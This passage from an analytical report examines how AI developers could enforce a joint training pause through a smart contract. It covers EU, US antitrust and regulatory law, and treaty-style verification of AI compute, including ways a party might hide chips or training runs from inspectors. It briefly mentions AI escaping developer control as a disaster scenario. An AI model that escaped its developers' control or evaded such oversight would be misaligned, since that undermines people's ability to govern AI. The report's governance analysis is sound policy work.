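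The pause would be easier to control even if nobody could change its code. A, B and C have offices and bank accounts, and a court with power over all three could order them to sign the exit together. It could also order the fund to repay money, or order the issuer of a dollar-backed token to freeze the tokens. If the deposits were in ether and the code would not release them, the court could still make the company at fault pay damages from its other assets.

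### The EU rule on stopping smart contracts

European law already requires an off-switch in some smart contracts. Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VIII* reproduces, applies to firms that sell or deploy smart contracts to carry out agreements to make data available. These contracts must resist errors and manipulation, control who has access, and include a way to stop or reset them. They must also preserve records after a shutdown and match the agreement they carry out. The firm must assess whether its contracts meet these requirements and issue a declaration of conformity.

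The article probably does not apply to the pause, because A, B and C agree to limit computation, not to share data. It might apply if they bought a second program that automatically gave an inspector their training logs. Contracts that a company develops in-house exclusively for its own use are exempt, but a program for three rivals would be hard to fit into that exemption. According to the explanatory text, stopping a smart contract implies the consent of all parties, much like the pause's rule for a joint exit.

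Article 36 may be deleted. The European Commission proposed this on 19 November 2025, in changes marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025). The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, kept the deletion. It argues that terms such as "robustness" lack clear definitions and that an off-switch may be incompatible with ledgers nobody can alter.

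The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) opposes the deletion because it would remove minimum safeguards. Member states agreed on a negotiating position in October, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will start only once the Parliament has agreed on its own position. Until the two sides adopt a change, Article 36 remains law.

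### What directors can agree to

The directors of a listed developer would have to justify locking up $25 billion and delaying their best product. Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, generally accept a business decision that directors made in good faith, with adequate information and no personal interest in the outcome. This gives directors more freedom than Omohundro suggests. Citing companies' duty to their shareholders, he expects them to put profit ahead of preventing harm unless governments regulate AI. In the payoff table, a joint delay is worth $10 billion more to each company than a race, so a board could defend it on financial grounds alone.

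Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, has further grounds because its founders set it up as a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of others the company affects.

The duty to shareholders could cause more trouble once the pause has begun. If A's researchers discovered a method worth $1 trillion, its directors might decide that breaking the agreement and giving up $25 billion was good for the company. The law usually treats a breach of contract as a matter for compensation, so they could do this without committing an offence, but they could not lawfully disobey an injunction because it was profitable to do so.

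A listed company could not keep the pause secret, either, because US rules require a public filing within four business days of signing a major contract outside the ordinary course of business.

### Legal force without a blockchain

Governments can also make a company's promise binding through a mitigation agreement, which the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) uses when a foreign investment might endanger national security. The company accepts conditions, such as keeping certain data away from the investor, so that the deal can go ahead. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former CFIUS official explains that the law requires these agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The official notes that government lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should," which both appear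 in the White House accord's central commitment, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way.

The committee can penalize companies that breach these agreements. In 2024 it disclosed that T-Mobile had paid $60 million for breaching one it had signed when it merged with Sprint. The Treasury has since raised the maximum penalty, which can now reach the value of the transaction. But the committee can address only risks that arise from a foreign investment. A pause among three US developers involves no such investment, so Congress would have to create a similar power for AI.

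Automatic execution would add a deposit that the company has already paid. It would also give officials less discretion to overlook a breach or settle for less when they want the company's help elsewhere. A mitigation agreement can give an outside monitor a legal right to enter data centres and report to the government. The monitor could also sign the oracle's messages, which would raise q and allow a smaller deposit.

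Another route is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could punish developers that break public commitments, according to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. To enforce the ban on deceptive business practices, the FTC generally has to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. This would be easier to show for a promise about the safety of a chatbot they use than for one about when a developer trains an unreleased model.

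The penalty may also come too late. In cases about broken promises, the FTC often obtains an order first and can seek large civil penalties only if the company violates it. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises with such an order in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. A six-month pause would be long over by then. On day 40, A could also announce that it was withdrawing its promise, and the FTC would struggle to call an open change of plan deceptive.

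The Cato commentary also raises the opposite concern. Nobody has defined which sanctions the government may impose for breaking the White House accord, so officials would have wide discretion and could abuse it.

A smart contract would set the penalty in advance, and A could not escape it by withdrawing on day 40. B and C would not have to show that any consumer had been misled. But the FTC can demand internal documents and sworn testimony from a company under investigation, while the contract's oracle has access only to the information A has agreed to share.

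## Staying within competition law

The FTC could also investigate A, B and C for keeping their promise. It enforces US competition law alongside the Justice Department, and rivals that agree to hold back a product may break that law even if they do it for safety.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade in some way, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. Anyone who challenges the pause has to show that the companies made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably.

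### What Section 1 prohibits

The Supreme Court has described an agreement as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". It need not be in writing, and a court can infer it from what companies do. Companies that watch one another and act alike have not made an agreement by doing so. If A announces a delay and B decides on its own to delay in response, neither has broken Section 1. A, B and C could hardly claim to have acted independently after locking up $75 billion under shared terms.

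*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) defines an output restriction as an agreement between competitors to limit the production, development or availability of products or services. A pause that limited only the size of training runs would still limit what companies could sell, even if each remained free to release whatever it liked, because they can't sell models that nobody has trained. The Justice Department has also treated slower development as a restraint. In 1969 it accused the largest US car makers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without a trial.

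Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as per se illegal, which means they condemn them without weighing their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing a restraint's benefits to competition against its harms. The law firm Holland & Knight expects the choice between these standards to decide the outcome for pacing agreements. It says a safety justification would be unlikely to save a pact if a court found that its sole purpose was to restrict output.

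Judges sometimes hesitate to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with an arrangement, or when rivals must agree on something for their product to exist. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams cannot play without common rules, but it still found the limits unlawful. A, B and C can each build a model without the others, so they would have to rely on the novelty of their agreement to avoid the per se rule.

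Private plaintiffs who win such a case can claim three times their loss, and each company is liable for the whole amount. If 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a jury decides that the six-month pause made their subscriptions worth 10 per cent less, the loss is $600 million and the damages are $1.8 billion. That is more than the $1.6 billion it costs each company to lock up its deposit.

An illegal pact would also be easier to escape. If A discovered the $1 trillion method, it could argue that B and C had no right to an injunction, because courts generally refuse to order conduct that the Sherman Act forbids. A might also ask for its deposit back, although courts are often reluctant to help any party to an illegal agreement.

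### Whether safety is a defence

The main obstacle to a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price for a project. The society argued that price competition would produce cheap work that endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, a judge asks how a restraint affects competition, not whether competition is good. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

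A, B and C would defend the pause by arguing that competition pushes them to train too soon, which is much the same argument the engineers made. They could therefore lose even if they avoided the per se rule.

Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind, because its risks are catastrophic, widespread and borne largely by people outside any transaction. Competition does little to protect those people, since they cannot reward a careful developer by buying from it. But badly built bridges also endanger strangers, and the Court knew that when it ruled against the engineers. The stronger distinction is that society can compensate victims and build better bridges after a collapse, whereas it might not recover from a large enough AI disaster. This argument is serious, but a judge who accepted it would be making an exception that the Court said only Congress could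 make.

The plaintiffs would also ask why each company gains $10 billion more from a joint delay than from a race. A gain from avoiding a disaster supports the companies' explanation, but a gain from buying fewer chips and selling old models for longer looks like the profit of an ordinary cartel. The companies should estimate both gains before they sign.

### Coordinated pausing and its legal risk

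A pause that starts only when a test finds danger might be easier to defend than one that starts on a fixed date. Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme works like this:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and also pause work on similar models.
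4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. The developers resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to set this up. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) assesses the legal risk of each.

| Version | What the developers promise | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
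|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though they face public pressure to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each signs its own contract with the same auditor and pauses if any developer's model fails | Intermediate, because one company's failure still holds back another's product |
| Formal pact | They contract with one another to commission tests, report failures and pause | High, because a court may find the pact per se illegal |
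| Legal requirement | Nothing, because a law or regulation makes them pause | None, if they only do what the law requires |

The agreement among A, B and C is formal, and it may be even harder to defend than the one in the table because it stops large runs for 180 days whether or not any model has failed a test.

The companies could reduce the risk by each signing a separate contract with the same auditor. A, for example, would promise the auditor not to start any run above 10^27 operations while any frontier model scored above 60 per cent on the weapons test and lacked agreed safeguards. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests with no room for discretion would help the companies argue for the rule of reason. The auditor could also withhold the name of the model that failed, so that B would not learn about A's research. But a court might still treat the three contracts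 as a single agreement among the companies.

### What a ledger record adds

Felstead's central objection is that the features that make a pause effective (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection) also prove that the parties agreed to it. A cartel needs the same features, because price-fixers have to discover and punish secret discounts.

This objection matters most if the companies plan to deny that they have an agreement. If A, B and C sign openly, nobody has to prove that the agreement exists, and the dispute is about whether it is reasonable. An end date, public terms and an outside auditor could then help show that the restraint goes no further than its purpose requires. A court would weigh that evidence under the rule of reason, but not under the per se rule.

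Plaintiffs can allege an illegal agreement even without a written one, as they do in *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September 2026. Four subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) of agreeing to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. The plaintiffs present Amodei's September essay as the offer and his rivals' public replies as the acceptance. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

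Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. The plaintiffs also cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. These are allegations, and executives who publicly endorse the same idea have not necessarily promised one another anything.

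If A, B and C used a smart contract, plaintiffs would have to infer much less. The ledger would permanently show when each company paid in, that no deposit was at risk until all three had arrived, and what each company would lose by training a larger model. The record might also help the companies by showing that the code limited training runs and did not mention prices, but it could not prove that they had made no other deal.

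### Separate contracts that depend on rivals

The companies might try to avoid an agreement by never contracting with one another. For example, A could publish a program that takes A's own $25 billion if A starts a run above the limit while B and C have similar programs in force. B and C could then each publish one.

Each company acted alone and was free to do nothing, which counts in the companies' favour. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described even tacit coordination on prices as "not in itself unlawful". If a company may watch a rival's prices and match them, it may probably also pause when it sees a rival do so.

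*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) counts against them. The manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and demanded that they impose certain conditions on competing cinemas. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed it. The Court held that accepting an invitation to join a common plan was enough to establish an unlawful conspiracy. A's program resembles that letter because it names the rivals and describes a plan that works only if they take part, and B's program looks like an acceptance.

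The case against the companies seems stronger. A court could infer an agreement from how each program depends on the others, particularly if no company would have locked up $25 billion on its own. The more closely the three programs work like a single contract, the weaker the claim that the companies decided independently.

A could get into trouble even if B and C ignored its invitation. The FTC treats an unanswered invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons. Valassis's chief executive had used a public call with investors to describe how his company would behave if its only rival helped end a price war.

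A would be safer publishing a program that referred only to A. The program could forbid a large run for 30 days, or until A's own model passed a safety test. After the 30 days, A could look at what B and C had done and decide whether to renew. Anthropic's six-week delay had this form, since it depended on Anthropic's own safety work. But A would have to commit first without knowing whether anyone would follow, a problem the joint contract's opening rule solves.

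### Safety as a cover for collusion

Some critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition as much as from AI. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both stricter safety rules and an exemption. He said the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

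A pause could be profitable for A, B and C even if it made nobody safer. They would spend less on chips and could keep selling their current models without fear that a rival would soon release a better one. While negotiating the limit, they might also learn the size and timing of one another's next training runs, which would help them coordinate releases and prices. And if they persuaded the government to require expensive audits of every large run, X might find it harder to catch up.

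Some verification tools would reduce these risks. The auditor could tell B and C only that it had found no breach, and a zero-knowledge proof could confirm a test score without revealing the model. The companies could publish the contract, let X join on equal terms, and commit the money they saved on chips to safety research. But a contract in which rivals shared their profits would be hard to tell apart from a cartel dividing its gains.

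None of these measures would show that the limit itself was necessary. An outsider with technical knowledge and no stake in the companies' profits would have to judge that, and could reasonably ask why each company did not do the safety work alone. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". His argument is convincing if a safe product gives its maker an advantage, but less so if A loses the market by waiting, which is the problem the pause is meant to solve.

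### Ways to make a pause lawful

**Research ventures.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason to companies that contract to do research together. If they notify the agencies, they also face only single damages, which would reduce the $1.8 billion in the earlier example to $600 million. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover joint work on safety tests but not a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict what members supply. It also excludes most limits on members' other research. He suggests that Congress add an exception for pauses that respond to specific risks through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

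Until December 2024, the two agencies had guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones" for groups with no more than 20 per cent of a market, or for research that faced at least three independent competing efforts. If X were the only other frontier developer, A, B and C would probably have met neither condition. The agencies have since opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and Felstead reported in June 2026 that several respondents had asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety.

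In September, the head of the antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, said the government was considering updating its 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said none had asked. Mondaq notes that the 2014 guidance covers technical data about threats and does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development.

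A, B and C could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the Department currently intends to challenge a plan. They would have to ask before paying their deposits, because the procedure covers only proposed conduct. A favourable letter might persuade a judge, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

Amodei wrote that the government could mediate between AI developers or at least enable their talks. Official encouragement alone would not make an agreement immune from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise prices, but the Supreme Court said that even tacit approval gave no immunity. AI developers would therefore risk antitrust liability if they relied on the White House accord or a friendly meeting with officials.

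The Defense Production Act offers firmer protection. Officials can sponsor a voluntary agreement that serves national defence, and companies that follow it gain a legal defence against antitrust suits. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It is unclear whether an agreement to reduce output would qualify.

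Congress could create a new exemption from competition law. It created one for cybersecurity in 2015, allowing companies to exchange information about threats and help one another respond. Felstead describes a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would do the same for "information or assistance" aimed at preventing risks from frontier models. That would protect a warning from A to B about a failed test. It is less clear that a promise not to train a model counts as assistance, so a bill meant to cover the pause should explicitly include such promises.

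In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to legislate an antitrust exemption for AI. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to debate whether such cooperation needed special protection.

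Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. That may be true of shared tests and warnings, but a joint limit on training is the hardest to justify under competition law.

**A law that imposes the pause.** If a statute required A, B and C to pause, their compliance would not be a conspiracy. They could also campaign for the statute together, because the Sherman Act does not cover genuine lobbying. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the *Buist* plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

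Such a law would have to cover training as well as release. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster. The disaster would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and it would have to cost over $1 billion or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. That power would not stop a training run above 10^27 operations before anyone knew what the model could do.

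In late November, Tam's *United States* described several bipartisan proposals for suspending or shutting down dangerous AI systems, none of which had become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, while the White House stayed Republican. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees openings for legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain. A company that wants to start a joint pause in early 2027 therefore cannot count on a statute.

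### The position in the European Union

US approval would not protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies to agreements that restrict competition in the EU, even if the companies are based elsewhere. It lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", so A could not argue that a limit on training falls outside it. It also covers concerted practices, in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. Three programs that depend on one another would probably count as a concerted practice.

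In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The three companies had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The case shows that an agreement about technical development can break competition law even without price-fixing. A, B and C could reply that their pause aims to make products safer, whereas the car makers held back a technology that would have reduced pollution.

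EU law has no exact equivalent of the per se rule. Even a serious restriction can be lawful under Article 101(3) if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The restriction is indispensable to that benefit.
- It does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

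The companies would have to prove all four conditions. Competition from X and from smaller models might satisfy the last, but indispensability would be hard to prove if each company could do the same safety work alone. The companies would also need to show that avoiding a disaster counts as progress that benefits consumers. The EU's rules on joint research, which Felstead quotes, favour companies that contribute complementary skills, assets or activities, whereas a company that joins a pause mainly agrees to hold back.

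If the companies failed to prove their case, the Commission could fine each of them up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The restrictive terms would also be void, so an EU court would not enforce the limit on training. The program could still send A's deposit to the fund, however.

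## Comparing the contract with treaty verification

A treaty would avoid the antitrust problem, as would any law that imposes the pause. It could also cover X, the developer that never joined the contract. Suppose A, B and C are in the United States and X is in China. A, B and C cannot send an inspector into X's data centres, but a treaty between the two governments could give inspectors the right to enter all four companies' sites.

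### From a declaration to a response

Arms-control treaties differ in detail, but those with strong verification usually work in roughly this order:

1. Each state declares what the treaty covers, such as its nuclear material or chemical plants.
2. Inspectors visit the declared sites, count what they find, and leave seals and cameras behind.
3. Governments use satellites and spies to look for anything missing from the declarations.
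4. A state whose declaration doesn't fit the evidence gets a chance to explain.
5. If the explanation fails, a council of member states decides whether the state has broken the treaty.
6. Governments choose a response, which may be sanctions, a new bargain, force or nothing.

North Korea went through all six steps. In May 1992 it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, a list of its nuclear material and claimed to have separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch. The inspectors' analysis pointed to several batches, and American satellite photographs showed what looked like undeclared waste stores. When the IAEA asked to inspect those stores in February 1993, North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement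 and reported the breach to the UN Security Council, which urged the country to cooperate but imposed no sanctions.

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for about eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium programme. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test, 13 years after the board's finding.

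The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, the OPCW. Syria joined the convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, and by June 2014 ships had carried away the last of that stock. But inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. In April 2020 an OPCW team concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Member states suspended Syria's voting rights a year later. Russia and China had already vetoed Security Council sanctions over earlier attacks.

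In both cases the inspectors found good evidence of a breach, but governments responded slowly or weakly. Syria lost its vote four years after the attack on Ltamenah, while the pause among A, B and C lasts 180 days. Governments may also not use the powers they have. The chemical convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

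Other treaties have done better. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in about three years and inspected each other's bases. Both governments wanted that result, and each could see the other's missiles being cut up.

### What AI inspectors would have to check

Inspectors of AI would be looking for computation, which leaves less to see than a missile. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides their job into four questions:

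- Did each declared use of AI chips happen as the developer described it?
- Do the declared models, data and code follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do any large undeclared work?
- Does anyone have a large stock of chips that nobody declared?

Anyone who wants to cheat will do so where the checks are weakest. If inspectors would catch a false training record 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time, a cheating government will hide a data centre, and better checks on training records will make no difference.

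Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. With enough development, any one of them could be enough to answer all four questions. The plan covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months.

| Layer | How it would work | Ready now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of their work or refuse forbidden work | Only in limited forms | Attackers may break the chips' security |
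| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips | No | The best version needs redesigned hardware |
| Outside sensors | Meters measure power and heat, and inspectors repeat some of the declared work | No | The measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to inspectors in private | Yes | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Yes | People can lie |
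| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Yes | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The security features could give inspectors the most precise record, but they would have to resist attacks by a government that possesses the chips. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of two such features. If the chips already in use proved insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

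Taps and sensors avoid that expense because inspectors could add them to existing chips. Both sides would have to examine the devices first, since a network tap could also be used to steal a model. A tap is useful only if the data is unencrypted or the inspectors have the key.

Sensors need no key, but inspectors have to infer from outward signs what work the chips are doing. If a declared job should take 10 days on A's chips but takes 14, A's software may be inefficient, or A may have used four days for something else. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, gives an example in which they do 50 per cent more work than the run requires. At that rate, a declared run of 8 × 10^26 operations would leave a margin of 4 × 10^26, and inspectors would have to establish whether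 A had repeated operations or used the margin for another model.

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft. If each person who knew of a violation had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent with 287 people and 18 per cent with 20. The 1 per cent is invented, but the calculation illustrates why a developer that was cheating would keep the group small. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may make it easier to keep the group small by automating engineers' work.

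Using several layers together would increase the chance of exposing a hidden run. If three independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing it, at least one would do so 87.5 per cent of the time. With q at 0.875, the deposit needed from A in the earlier example would fall from $20.8 billion to $11.7 billion, assuming the extra checks produced no extra false alarms.

### How long the tools would take

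Scher and Thiergart attached rough development times to many of these tools in November 2024. They also rated each tool's feasibility.

| Tool | What it would show | Estimated time | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of AI chips | Who owns each chip and where it is | Under 1 year | High |
| Chip counts by inspectors | Whether the registry is accurate | Under 1 year | High |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot train one large model together | Under 1 year | High |
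| Joint control of data-centre entrances | That chips are not coming or going secretly | Under 2 years | High |
| Comparison of power use with approved work | Whether chips have changed tasks | Under 2 years | High |
| Timed signals to chips | Roughly where each chip is | 2 to 4 years | High |
| Partial re-running of declared work | Whether a training record is true | 1 to 5 years | Medium |
| FlexHEG enclosures | Whether chips are following the rules | 2 to 5 years | Medium |

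Better access can make up for missing technology. Inspectors can count chips today if they are allowed into the building. If a government refuses them entry, the parties may have to wait years for chips that can securely report their own location.

The connection limits are promising for a pause that has to start soon. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange big updates to the model. A chatbot can run on far fewer chips, and only text has to pass in and out. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. They could check the cables with cameras and visits, without reading any code. At the speed assumed earlier, 128 chips could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 180 days, one five-hundredth of the limit that A, B and C chose.

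The limits would hinder some permitted work, such as generating video. Researchers are also learning to train models over slower connections, which could make the limits ineffective. Scher and Thiergart doubt that tools designed for today's threats would withstand AI systems far more capable than people.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

Both plans rely heavily on tracking chips from the factory, because inspectors can't count on finding every secret data centre. Scher and Thiergart report that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip there and later check a random sample of owners.

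Suppose a registry lists two million chips and a government has secretly moved 64,000 of them, enough for a run of 10^27 operations in 180 days. If inspectors asked to see 142 randomly chosen chips, the sample would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one that had moved. The chips would need identities that are hard to copy, or the government could show the inspectors substitutes.

This sample, like the earlier one of A's chips, would miss any chips not on the list. Millions of AI chips were already in use before anyone proposed to track them, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record. Governments would have to trace those chips through sales records, company reports and intelligence. Inspectors would also need access to any new factory, because a country could otherwise make unregistered chips there.

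Searching for buildings is a useful backup. Satellite images can reveal a large construction site, but they may not show whether it is an AI data centre or an ordinary one. Scher and Thiergart think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but that a state could probably hide a site with 5,000. A training run that needs 100,000 chips could be split across twenty such sites, and a government could afford this even if it added 30 per cent to the run's cost.

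Inspectors also need to find smaller groups of chips as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in about two years and four months, 5,000 chips could do what 64,000 can do now, even if chips don't get faster. The IAEA has an easier target, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink every year. Baker and colleagues conclude that inspectors probably can't keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely, but that verification would give countries time to prepare defences.

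A party that cheats by hiding its chips could still be caught by other checks. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre. Satellites might miss it, but building it might require hiring one of the few companies that know how, and each contractor adds more people who could reveal the project.

A, B and C can't spy on one another legally or compel a chip factory to open its records. But a company is usually worse at hiding things than a government. It has to pay suppliers, keep accounts and obey local law, and its employees can often leave for a competitor. A, B and C may therefore need less evidence from one another than the United States and China would.

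### The two approaches, task by task

| Task | Treaty | Smart contract |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the limit | Governments negotiate, often for years, and may leave terms vague | The companies can agree on exact terms sooner, but the code needs an oracle to apply them |
| Detecting a breach | Inspectors have a legal right of access, and governments add intelligence | The oracle sees what the companies have agreed to show it |
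| Judging a breach | Member states vote, and may protect an ally | A panel rules within 30 days |
| Punishing a breach | Governments may impose sanctions, use force or do nothing | The program takes the deposit and can do nothing more |
| Correcting errors | Governments can withdraw a finding and lift sanctions | The panel can reject a false report, but undoing a payment needs a court or the fund |
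| Adapting | Amendments are slow, though some treaties allow faster technical changes | All three companies can change the terms quickly if the code allows it |
| Leaving | A state gives notice, usually of a few months | All three sign, or one company breaks the limit and gives up its deposit |
| Reaching non-members | Governments can restrict trade or offer benefits for joining | The program has no power over them |

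The case for a treaty is strongest on the table's points about access and non-members. Governments can open data centres, track chips, and offer X's government something in return for restraint. They can also match the response to the evidence, whereas the contract takes either all of A's $25 billion or nothing. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, inspectors who saw an odd power reading would ask for an explanation before investigating further, demanding a temporary shutdown or seeking a partial penalty.

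Discretion is also a treaty's main weakness, because a powerful member can use it to protect a friend. In a contract, the companies set the penalty before any of them knows who will be accused, and no government can veto the payment on the blockchain itself. The companies could also start in early 2027, before diplomats had agreed on what counts as an AI chip. If they only need reassurance about one another for six months, a treaty could come too late to provide it.

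### Why a deposit binds a state poorly

Governments could try to combine these advantages by posting deposits themselves. But a $25 billion deposit is little more than the US federal government spends in a day. If a government valued a decisive lead in AI at $5 trillion, the formula used for A would require a deposit of about $10.4 trillion at q = 0.5, more than a year of US federal spending. Its leaders might also refuse to assign any monetary value to national survival.

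A large financial loss doesn't always change a government's course. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, 12 times A's deposit, and Russia kept fighting. The case shows how much a government may be willing to lose, but it doesn't prove that a known deposit would fail to deter, because nobody had fixed Russia's penalty in advance.

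A state can also interfere with the penalty in ways that A cannot. It can order a token issuer on its territory to freeze the money, force key holders to sign, or pass a law that cancels the agreement. Suing it abroad is difficult because courts generally can't seize property that another state uses for public purposes. A deposit held outside the state's territory would be safer from these actions, but few governments would leave trillions of dollars under a rival's influence.

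### Adding a ledger to inspections

A blockchain could still help inspectors by storing declarations so that nobody can change them unnoticed. In 2020, Finland's nuclear regulator, the Stimson Center and the University of New South Wales presented SLAFKA, a prototype ledger for nuclear material accounts. It ran on a permissioned blockchain, which only approved members can use. The prototype showed that a shared ledger could handle this kind of accounting, but it could not show whether inspectors would catch more cheating. The oracle problem also applies to nuclear records.

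Within one country, a database with signed entries would probably work as well as a shared ledger, because the operators already report to one regulator. Two rival governments can rely on signed messages, since each keeps its own copy. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their nuclear forces under the New START treaty without a shared ledger.

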